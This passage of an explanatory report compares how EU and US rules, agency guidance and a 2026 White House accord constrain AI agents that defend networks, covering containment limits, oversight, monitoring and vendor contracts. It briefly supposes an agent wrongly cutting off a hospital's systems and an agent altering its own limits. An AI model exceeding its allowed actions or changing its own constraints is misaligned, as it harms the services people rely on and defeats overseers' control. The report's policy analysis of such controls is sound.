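| DORA | Law | Financial firms in the EU | Not required |
| Five Eyes and NCSC guidance | Advice | Organizations that use AI agents | Limits recommended |
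| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Six AI companies | None announced |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for running AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply. But the act's introductory text says components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that only defends a network therefore probably falls outside the high-risk class, although one that also helped run a power grid might not.

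The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to stop them, but even for these it sets no fixed limit on how much a system may do. Many of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, though the date makes little difference to a typical defense agent.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies through each member state's own law and covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Organizations must take proportionate measures, including plans for handling incidents and keeping services running, and must assess whether the measures work. Senior management must approve and oversee the measures and can be held liable for failures. Management's role resembles the chief executive's under the Market Access Rule, but NIS2 doesn't require a gateway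 that rejects actions.

NIS2 may also cover an outage the agent causes. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, even if no attacker is involved. If an agent wrongly disconnected a hospital's main systems and severely disrupted its work, the hospital would probably have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours.

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025 and comes closest to addressing containment. Article 9 mentions automated mechanisms for isolating affected systems as one option, and requires firms to design network connections they can cut immediately. Management is ultimately responsible for technology risk, a suitably independent control function must oversee it, and most firms must review their framework for managing it at least once a year.

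An EU investment firm can run two fast programs under quite different rules. RTS 6 lists the limits its trading algorithm must have. DORA allows the agent defending the firm's network to isolate systems automatically and leaves the firm to decide how many isolations are too many.

The U.S. Market Access Rule covers orders to trade securities and has no obvious counterpart for containment. A June 2026 executive order focuses on cybersecurity but mainly concerns government oversight of new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that this review is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch.

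The guidance from the Five Eyes agencies and the NCSC is more specific than these laws but doesn't bind companies. A regulator or court might still use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, especially under laws that require "appropriate" measures without listing them all.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary AI safety accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and as leaving room for federal legislation later.

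The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies agreed to in December:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

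Stan adds that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That goal is relevant to an agent that might alter its own limits, but the announced controls monitor models, and monitoring doesn't necessarily block an action as a gateway would.

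The accord shares some parts with the Market Access Rule, including internal controls and a regular review by senior people. It also adds the outside check that some commenters wanted from the SEC in 2010. But the accord is only a promise, whereas a broker can be fined for ignoring the rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves", which the SEC refused to let brokers' customers do.

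A hospital or bank that runs a defense agent on one of these companies' models isn't a party to the accord, so it can't rely on the accord to limit the agent. It can make some limits binding through its own contract with the agent's vendor. The contract could forbid the vendor from raising the cap without the customer's written approval, require notice before any update that changes what the agent can do, and give the customer a copy of every containment command. The customer would still have to check that the vendor complied. Similarly, the SEC lets a broker hand some compliance checks to another broker by written contract, but the first broker must keep reviewing how well the checks work and remains responsible if they fail.
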